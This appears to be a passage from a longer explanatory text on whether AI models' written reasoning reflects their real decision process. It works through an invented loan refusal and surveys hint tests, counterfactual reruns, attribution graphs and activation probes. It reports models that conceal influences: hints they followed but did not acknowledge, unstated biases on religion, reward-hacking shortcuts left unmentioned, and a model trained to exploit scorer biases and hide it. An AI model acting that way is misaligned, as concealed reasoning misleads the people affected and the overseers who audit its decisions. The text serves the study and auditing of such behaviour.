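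*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reading the chain of thought is imperfect but worth doing alongside other safety methods. That is sound advice for someone watching an agent carry out a long plan. It helps less with a short decision, and Emmons and colleagues themselves name auditing for bias, which would cover the loan refusal, as an area where the text may be rationalisation.

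| Recorded decision | Likely role of the written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Refusing a loan on a ratio and a limit | Optional: one division and one comparison |
| Putting a complaint into a category | Optional |
| Rejecting a job applicant from a short CV | Optional |
| Reconciling a year of payments across several accounts | Carries at least part of the computation |
| Tracing a fault through a large program | Carries at least part of the computation |
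| Following a chain of payments, then judging a customer "suspicious" | Needed for the payments, optional for the judgement |

The last row is probably the hardest for an examiner. Pages of real, checkable work on the payments make the record look trustworthy, but something like the customer's nationality could have changed the final judgement without being mentioned. The boundary between the rows also depends on the model. Earlier models would have had to write out their working to solve a problem that takes a person half an hour, but by AISI's measurement GPT-6 Astra can solve some of these problems without doing so.

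## Testing the recorded reasons from outside the model

An examiner who can rerun the loan model doesn't have to take its stated reason on trust. One kind of experiment changes the input, for instance by removing the clerk's note, and checks whether the outcome moves and whether the reasons mention the note. Another keeps the input and edits the reasoning text, to see whether the answer depends on it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match such tests to the faults they can reveal:

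| Test | What the examiner changes | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Adds or removes an influence in the input | The model settled on an answer first and the text justifies it afterwards |
| Perturbation test | Cuts or corrupts the reasoning text | The model needs to write something, but the words don't describe what it computes |
| Paraphrase test | Rewords the text and keeps its meaning | The exact wording carries hidden information |

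A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three companies had reported a full set of tests.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests follow the design that Turpin and colleagues used in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a biasing feature to a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and compared the model's replies with and without it. The feature changed the answers, but the explanations never mentioned it. The LessWrong post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this comparison roughly holds the reasoning constant while the answer changes, which exposes the direct route from prompt to answer described in the previous section.

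*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with an illegitimate shortcut to a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut but, on most of the tasks, almost never mentioned it.

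Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint, and keep the answer and the reasoning.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the answer that the hint named.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

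The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to size. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation", the model chose this answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
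| Question metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The clerk's note most resembles the professor's opinion, since both are advice from a person with some standing. The models disclosed that kind of influence in only about half of the cases, and more often disclosed the influence of hints that seemed like cheating.

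Young also searched separately for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt only told the models to select one answer, so short replies without commentary are to be expected. Either way, a lender that stores only the "reason" field could lose an acknowledgement that the model wrote in its chain of thought.

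One weakness of the procedure is that it compares only one run with another. A model whose answer varies between runs may switch by chance and be wrongly counted as following a hint. Young set the temperature to zero, which reduces such switches but doesn't rule them out.

### Influences that arrive with the file

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message. For a loan model, the influence is more likely to be in a document, perhaps one that the harness fetched with a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of which side the user favoured.

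The design crosses two factors. The evidence came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with identical wording. It was also either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers then computed three rates:

- cue-following rate = share of all answers that take the favoured side
- disclosure rate = share of those answers whose reasoning states a decision to suit the preference
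- undisclosed adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − disclosure rate)

For example, if a model follows the cue in half of its answers and discloses this in 30% of those, undisclosed adoption is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of all answers.

All 15 models disclosed less when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. When the researchers showed 11 of the models the evidence alone and asked which side it favoured, each was right more than 80% of the time, so misreading doesn't explain the lower disclosure.

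Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed it for seven of the 15, but for the Qwen models this was mostly because undisclosed adoption rose for user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A lender therefore can't assume that telling a model to "state every source you relied on" will get the clerk's note into the record.

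These results come from open-weight models, and the researchers wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves instead of letting the model generate it. For the leading closed models, outsiders depend largely on what developers publish. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its own models, though less in the more powerful ones.

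### Natural influences on loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran counterfactual tests on a task very like the lender's. They used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models. A language model read 30 of the applications and proposed attributes that might affect a decision. Another wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it, and the model under test decided both. The researchers reported an attribute as an undisclosed influence if it passed two checks:

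- Decisions flipped significantly more often in one direction than in the other.
- The reasoning cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs that flipped.

In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one reply and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Neither reply gave religion as a reason. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

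Other undisclosed effects on loans were of similar size, from 1.5 to 6 points. Five models favoured women, and two favoured applications in a formal tone. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed one model to favour or disfavour an attribute. The method found 85% of these planted biases and got the direction right each time. But it can find biases only in attributes that someone proposes. An examiner who never thinks of the clerk's note won't test it, which is a good reason to read the whole stored input before choosing what to change.

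### Rerunning the loan refusal

Suppose the examiner has the lender's stored inputs and access to the same model version, and reruns the decision 200 times under each of three conditions. All counts are invented.

| Condition | Refusals in 200 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| File as recorded | 180 | 90% |
| Ratio cut from 46% to 40% | 168 | 84% |
| Clerk's note removed | 44 | 22% |

To lower the ratio, the examiner changes the monthly debt payments from $2,300 to $2,000 in both the application and the credit report, because an inconsistent file could affect the model in other ways. The test that removes the note should include a further condition in which a neutral note of the same length replaces it, to check that the advice made the difference rather than the presence of a note. The examiner should also set the number of runs beforehand, because stopping when the figures look striking exaggerates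 them.

Cutting the ratio lowered the refusal rate by 6 percentage points, and removing the note lowered it by 68. Both figures come from a limited number of runs, so each needs a margin of error. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from n runs each, an approximate 95% interval is:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the note, this gives 0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.22 × 0.78/200), or 0.68 ± 0.07.

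| Change | Fall in refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cut to 40% | 6 points | about −1 to 13 |
| Note removed | 68 points | about 61 to 75 |

The note clearly has a large effect on this application. The ratio may have a small effect or none, since its interval includes zero. With 800 runs per condition and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 9 points, and the examiner could conclude that the ratio had some effect. 200 runs would be too few to detect effects as small as those Arcuschin and colleagues measured.

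The second row of counts also undermines the stated reason. A ratio of 40% is within the 43% limit, so the recorded sentence no longer justifies refusal, yet the model still refuses 84% of the time. The examiner should read the reasons the model gives in those 168 refusals. If it now cites short employment or a thin credit history, neither of which it mentioned before, it is probably producing whatever justification the file will support.

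#### Changing both factors together

These three conditions still don't show what the ratio does when there is no note. For that, the examiner needs a fourth, with the ratio at 40% and the note removed. Here are two invented results that it might produce:

| Refusals with the ratio at 40% and no note | Effect of the ratio when there is no note | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 200 | 22% − 3% = 19 points (about 13 to 25) | The model does respond to the ratio, but the note usually overrides it |
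| 42 of 200 | 22% − 21% = 1 point (about −7 to 9) | The ratio has little or no effect, and something else explains the remaining refusals |

The first result means that the sentence about the ratio describes a real tendency of the model, but one that made little difference to this applicant. The second means that the sentence doesn't describe the model's behaviour on this file at all.

The fourth condition, which changes both factors, matters even more when either factor alone is enough to produce a refusal. Suppose the model refused 180 times with the file as recorded, 178 times with a lower ratio and 179 times without the note. An examiner who changed one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If changing both cut the refusals to 10, that would show that either factor alone had been enough to keep refusals high. Lawyers and philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

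Each added factor doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten factors would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conditions. In practice, an examiner tests the stated reason, a few likely alternatives, and the pairs among them.

### Editing the reasoning text

The other family of tests applies to a chain of thought that comes before the answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced several of them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), where they cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, then looked at whether the answer changed. Applied to the loan, with resampling as a fourth edit, the tests look like this:

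| Edit | What the examiner does | What a persistent refusal suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Cuts the text before the ratio appears and asks for the outcome | The model didn't need the later text |
| Insert an error | Changes "46%" to "36%" in the reasoning but not in the file | The model didn't rely on the figure in its text, or corrected it from the file |
| Paraphrase | Rewords every sentence | The wording carried no hidden information that the decision needed |
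| Resample | Deletes the text from one step onwards and lets the model continue many times | That step made little difference to the outcome |

The error test is ambiguous because a model can recover the right figure from elsewhere in the text or the file. If the model still refuses after the edit, it may have ignored its reasoning or checked it well.

Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the written steps varied greatly between tasks. It also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in their results, a model with 13 billion parameters appeared more faithful than both smaller and larger models. That later study checked whether the pattern holds in other model families. As its title suggests, the measure may score a capable model as unfaithful simply because the question is easy enough for it to answer correctly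 without its written steps.

These edits require access that the lender may not have. The examiner must be able to read the raw chain of thought, replace it with an altered version and have the model continue from there. Customers who receive only a summary of the chain of thought can't do this, but they can still change the input. The edits are also pointless when the model writes its reason after the outcome.

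#### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* turns these intuitions into three measurements. One is completeness, the absence of a shortcut from prompt to answer. The others are sufficiency, meaning that the reasoning is enough to predict the answer, and necessity, meaning that the answer changes if the reasoning does. The table applies them to the loan, with invented probabilities:

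| Property | How researchers measure it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A separate model reads only the reasoning and predicts the outcome. The measure is its remaining uncertainty, H(answer given reasoning). | It predicts refusal with 90% probability: 0.47 bits |
| Completeness | They block the loan model's access to the file while it answers, and measure how far its probabilities shift. | Refusal falls from 90% to 60%: 0.33 bits |
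| Necessity | They block its access to the reasoning instead. | Refusal falls from 90% to 89%: under 0.001 bits |

A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so 0.47 means the reasoning is informative but leaves some doubt. The last two rows use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In this example, a reader could guess the refusal from the reasoning, but the model hardly uses that reasoning and draws directly on the file.

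The framework has a second way to measure completeness and necessity. It calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's internal representation, then compares the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the reasoning's.

To validate the measures, the researchers compared two models that differed on an ordinary hint test. As scored by four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged influential hints in 89.4% of cases and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order. The necessity measure based on blocking access reversed the order, so an examiner who relied on it would have trusted the model that acknowledged hints less often. The completeness measure based on blocking also gave erratic results when a model was nearly certain of its answer, as is common in routine decisions. Agreement on one pair of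 models is weak evidence for the measures that succeeded, and the benchmark was itself a hint test.

#### Which steps matter

Du and colleagues, whose resampling experiment with a maths solution appeared in the previous section, define the importance of a step as a difference between two probabilities:

importance = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

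In this test, a step counts as consequential if it can be said with 95% confidence to have shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in one small model's maths solutions met that threshold.

They then trained other models to pick out those steps from the text alone. Of the steps that the better models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions that ended in a right answer. This is a problem for auditors, because the important steps seem hardest to identify from the text when a record reads smoothly and looks correct.

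Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test. They took 100 stories in which most readers thought the narrator had behaved badly, and asked a small reasoning model for its verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the narrator was not at fault, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. The hint had determined the verdict before the reasoning began, and even sentences that mentioned the hint had no effect on the verdict. A chain of thought can therefore acknowledge an influence, and so pass a hint test, without affecting the answer.

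A low score still doesn't prove that a step is unnecessary. The loan model's comparison of 46% with 43% could score zero because the model would write it again in every continuation.

#### Dependence between the steps

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at the connections between steps. A capable language model first draws a graph of the reasoning, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that it logically supports. The researchers then measure how strongly the model under test relies on earlier text when it predicts each step, and divide that dependence in two:

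unfaithfulness = dependence on steps outside the logical support ÷ total dependence

In an invented loan trace, the refusal might logically rest on "the ratio is 46%" and "the limit is 43%". If the model's prediction of "refuse" depends heavily on an earlier remark about the clerk, the score rises. The framework's other dimension is efficiency, the share of dependence on steps that lead to the answer rather than on side branches.

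Liu and colleagues tested the score by giving models private information that they could use but not acknowledge. When a model learned that an expert endorsed its original answer, the answer step's unfaithfulness score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. When the model received an outline of the solution instead, the score rose for the reasoning as a whole. The score therefore responds to hidden help and shows roughly where it entered the reasoning. The answer step's score was also higher when the model was less certain of its answer, but it was not consistently related to whether the answer was right, which fits the distinction between faithfulness and soundness.

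This measure has a significant gap for the lender because it takes the prompt as given at every step, so it can't directly show that "refuse" depended on a note in the file. It detects such an influence only if the note changes how the steps depend on one another. The shifts are also small averages over many problems, and the result depends on how a language model draws the graph.

### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

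*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that incompleteness accounts for part of the unfaithfulness that hint tests appear to find. Every explanation leaves things out, and omitting a hint doesn't make an explanation false. For example, the sentence "debt-to-income ratio of 46% exceeds the 43% limit" is true even if it leaves out other factors in the decision.

The objection correctly explains why a single unmentioned hint shouldn't condemn a model, but it is much weaker when the omitted factor was the main cause of the decision. Readers take the entry in a "reason" field to be the main reason, so leaving out something that changes the refusal rate by 68 points misleads them as effectively as a false statement would. The size of the counterfactual effect helps separate harmless omissions from serious ones, since omitting the note from the stated reason would have been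 reasonable if removing it from the input had changed the rate by only 1 point.

### Planted hints and ordinary files

Real prompts rarely include a line about stolen answer keys, so a model may recognise that a prompt with one is artificial. Gema and colleagues found signs that models suspected a test in up to 14% of responses in one condition, though under 5% for most models, and they excluded those responses from their main results. Evidence from material that nobody planted answers this objection better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and a different group of colleagues, reports unfaithful reasoning in natural settings too, as Young notes. The later loan study falls in between, because the researchers edited the applications but used attributes that real applications contain.

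The comparison also suggests that rates from hint tests don't carry over to ordinary decisions. In Young's study, hints that named the answer changed 20% to 45% of a model's answers on average, while the natural attributes in the loan study moved approvals by a few points. The clerk's note is more like a hint, because it recommends an outcome, but the examiner doesn't have to rely on that analogy. The note was already in the file, so the examiner can test its effect by removing it, without introducing anything artificial.

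### Measures that disagree

Young scored the same 10,276 responses in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found 69.7% faithful. A keyword search, with a panel of three models for unclear cases, found 82.6% faithful. For the professor hint, the figures were 53.9% by Sonnet's judgement and 97.3% by the keyword method. The two methods also ranked the 12 models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the keyword method and seventh by Sonnet's judgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) explains that a keyword search measures whether the text mentions a hint, which is different from whether the reasoning relies on it.

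Studies can differ just as widely. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with broader criteria for what counts as an acknowledgement.

Three invented sentences from the loan model's reasoning show how much the definition matters. The columns give the result that each study's published criterion would probably produce:

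| Sentence in the reasoning | Young's keywords | Sonnet's judgement | Gema and colleagues | Arcuschin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The clerk advises refusal. The ratio is 46%, so refuse." | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| "The clerk's note is not a factor here." | Disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
| "I will follow the clerk's advice." | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed |

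The second row is the most troubling. Arcuschin and colleagues count an explicit dismissal as disclosure, because it at least draws a reader's attention to the attribute. But if the note did change the outcome, the dismissal is a false denial. Readers therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of "90% faithful reasoning" unless the supplier also gives the hints it used, its criterion for faithfulness and the full prompt of any judge model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* recommends that researchers report such details with every rate.

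### What unfaithful text can still reveal

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, objected that hint tests set a higher standard than safety monitoring needs. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave each model maths problems that it had failed in all of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The model had to type its answer instead of choosing from a list, so it couldn't succeed by guessing. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue.

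Some of the 131 clues were trivial, and others took work to decipher. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't use the clue without written reasoning. It found only three where the text may have both left out the working and failed to mention the clue. Models often didn't acknowledge easy clues. But when another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem and the reasoning without seeing the prompt, it correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. Its success rate was about 99% even for the easiest clues.

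This is good evidence that a reader can learn a lot from text that conceals its source, but it probably doesn't extend to the loan refusal. The models in METR's experiment couldn't solve the problems, so their reasoning had to jump to the answer, and a careful reader could notice the jump. The loan model's reasoning needs no such jump, because the ratio already supports a refusal. The experiment also used models from 2025 and a prompt designed to make them rely on the clues. Newer models can do more without written working, so more clues now fall into the easy category.

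### From reruns to one logged decision

The applicant is complaining about a single refusal, but the results above are all rates. Comparing replies to related files, as Pres and colleagues propose, can reveal a general tendency. But the record contains only one reply, and nobody ran the same decision without the note, which would have settled whether the note affected the refusal.

The rates limit what could have happened. If each of 100 runs with the note had a twin that was identical except that its file had no note, about 90 of the runs and about 22 of the twins would end in refusal, going by the invented counts.

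- The overlap is largest if all 22 twins that refuse belong to runs that also refuse. Then 22 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, and the note made the difference in the other 68, or 76%.
- The overlap is smallest if as many of the 22 as possible belong to the 10 runs that approved. The remaining 12 must still belong to runs that refused, so the note made the difference in 78 of the 90, or 87%.

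Before allowing for sampling error, the note was decisive in 76% to 87% of refusals on this file, probably including the logged one. But at least 12 of every 90 refusals would have happened without the note, and the record doesn't show whether the logged refusal is one of those.

Removing the note also changes the model's probabilities at every later token, so there may be no single answer to what the same run would have produced without it. An examiner can get a clearer answer if the lender ran an open-weight model, stored the random seed and used software that repeats its calculations exactly. The examiner can then replay the logged run with the note deleted and everything else held fixed. If the model now approves, the note was necessary for the refusal under those settings. In a borderline case, though, deleting a blank line might also turn a refusal into an approval. As a control, the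 examiner should make several harmless edits, leaving the note in, and check that the model still refuses after each one.

The rate's value as evidence also depends on whose decisions it describes. The examiner's 200 runs all concern one application, while the 3.7 points in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues is an average over 2,500. That average could come from a small effect on every applicant or from a decisive effect on a few borderline ones, and it doesn't identify them. A rate from a newer version of the model is even weaker evidence, because that version didn't make the decision.

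Given these limits, the examiner could write, "Given this file, the model refuses mainly when the clerk's note is present, and the stated ratio has little effect while the note is there," which the counts support. The stronger claim that the note caused the refusal on record remains undecidable in Zhao's terms, although on these figures the odds favour it by at least three to one. The first statement may be enough for a complaint about how the lender treats files with hostile notes.

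## Looking inside the model

An examiner who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, can study the calculation that led to the logged refusal as well as rerun the model.

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long, and passes the lists to the next layer. These numbers are the activations. They depend on the applicant's file, while the weights are the same for every applicant. If the clerk's note affected the word "refused", it did so through the activations.

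Finding traces of the note in the model's activations doesn't show that the note affected the outcome, because the model processes the whole file, whether or not each part affects the result. To test for an effect, the examiner can overwrite some activations partway through the calculation, let the model continue, and see whether the output changes. This is like deleting the note from the file, except that the examiner changes a step within the calculation instead of the input.

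### How researchers build an attribution graph

The clearest demonstration comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with a method set out by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It starts from a practical difficulty, which is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The method has six steps:

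1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a sum ending in 5.
2. Run one prompt through the substitute and add "error nodes", which hold the difference between its activations and the original's. Copy the attention patterns, which determine how the model draws on earlier tokens, from the original and treat them as fixed.
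3. Choose one output token and calculate how strongly each active feature influenced the others and that token. The features are the nodes of the graph and the influences are its arrows.
4. Delete the nodes and arrows that contributed little.
5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar meanings.
6. Weaken or replace a group of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

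The last step is essential because the others describe the substitute, which may work differently from the model itself.

Haiku completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both routes contributed to the answer. When the researchers weakened the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had evidently used Texas as an intermediate step, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the original answer.

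### Adding 36 and 59

As described earlier, Haiku said it carried the one when it added 36 and 59, but graphs like this one showed that it used two paths instead. On the approximate path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

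The model produced its account in a conversation worded differently from the bare sum, so it might have used the schoolbook method there. The researchers checked by tracing the 95 in that conversation too, and found the same features as before.

They attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learns to add through a separate process, in which training adjusts its weights until the answers come out right, so its explanation need not match the method it uses.

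### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Another of their cases is closer to the clerk's note. Haiku had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then got 4.

In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer. The model had combined the suggested 4 with the coming multiplication by 5, and 4 / 5 = 0.8. The written steps ran from the cosine to the answer, while the computation had run from the answer to the cosine. Two further experiments supported this reading:

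- Weakening the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8.
- Changing the suggested answer consistently changed the reasoning so that it ended at the new suggestion. On a problem the model could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

An examiner could look for the same pattern in the loan refusal by tracing which features produced the stated reason, as well as which produced the outcome. If features for the clerk's advice helped produce the words "exceeds the 43% limit", and weakening them made the model write something else, the ratio would look like a justification chosen to fit the advice.

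In a version of the same cosine problem without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model seemed to be guessing, but the researchers couldn't rule out a computation that their method had missed. For the same reason, a graph of the refusal with no features for the clerk's note would be weak evidence that the note had no effect.

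### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An examiner investigating a disputed refusal has to use the prompt that led to it, and the method may not work on that prompt.

Some gaps follow from the method. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so whatever passes through them stays unexplained. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. In the cosine case, the graph showed how the model used the suggested answer but not why it did so. A graph of the loan refusal might show that the clerk's advice contributed to "refused" without showing why the model gave weight to the note.

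The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, as would an examiner who already suspects the note. The method is much less proven for discovering an influence that nobody suspects.

Ranking the causes can be difficult even with a good graph. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to give answers that the automated scorers used in training would rate highly, and to conceal that it was doing so. One of the scorers' supposed biases was to rate recipes higher if they contained chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features representing the scorers' biases contributed only weakly to that word, and less than features for ordinary recipes did. But when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A weak influence can decide an outcome if the alternatives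 are close, so an examiner shouldn't dismiss the clerk's note just because its arrow in the graph is thin.

There is some evidence that this kind of access matters when a model has a hidden objective. The LessWrong digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25* describes an exercise in which teams searched for one. A team with only ordinary customer access failed to find it. The organisers then compared several techniques, and the two that worked best were analysing the training data and analysing the model's internal features.

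### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

An examiner may need to know only when the model settled on refusal. Probes like Belay's can help if researchers train them to predict the final answer from the activations.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which require graduate-level science and several steps of reasoning. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

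- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- They cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had settled on, if any.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text could identify the answer only later. The researchers call such reasoning "performative" because the text continues as if the answer were still undecided. Their measure compares how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rise during the reasoning. A value near zero means the two rise at about the same rate, as they should if the written steps are producing the answer.

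| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. One of the questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed above 90% throughout.

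Much of this text was also unnecessary for reaching the right answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens. Du and colleagues found something similar by resampling small models on maths problems. Switching on a model's longer reasoning mode helped mainly by raising the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step, from 24% to 61%.

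Some of the written reasoning was genuine. Per step, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation about twice as often in responses where the probe was less confident. Hesitation in a decision record is therefore some evidence that the model's answer was still open. But the researchers found that neither the written hesitation nor the change in the probe's reading consistently came first, so the hesitation may not mark when the answer changed.

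Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's activation at a time, did little better than chance. The successful probes combined activations from many tokens and learned which tokens to weight most heavily. An examiner who finds nothing with a simple probe may have used the wrong type.

Suppose a probe trained on the loan model's decisions estimates a 94% chance of refusal after the model has read the file but before it has written anything. The sentences it later writes about the ratio probably didn't cause the refusal. The ratio itself still might have, because the model can divide $2,300 by $5,000 without writing anything down, and the probe shows only when the model decided.

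### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question its makers trained it on. Natural Language Autoencoders are meant to report whatever an activation contains, in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models. Each autoencoder has two parts, which start as copies of the model under study:

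1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of them.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, gives the reason for this roundabout design. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. The researchers instead score the reconstruction:

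share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so by this measure the descriptions missed 20% to 40% of the variation. Before the main training, the researchers trained both parts on summaries of the text that produced each activation, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. This first stage also helps keep the descriptions readable, because a description can score well without being in meaningful language.

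The researchers checked the descriptions in several other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. That led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The team could therefore confirm the explanation without relying on the autoencoder.

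The researchers also tested whether the content of a description affected the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes elsewhere, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

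### Words that an activation makes more likely

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a different way of reading activations, the Jacobian lens. According to Belay, its purpose is to find internal representations that the model is likely to express in its output. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each later number in a calculation changes when an earlier number changes slightly.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these tables over a large number of token positions. This produces one fixed table for each layer:

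reading = average Jacobian × activation

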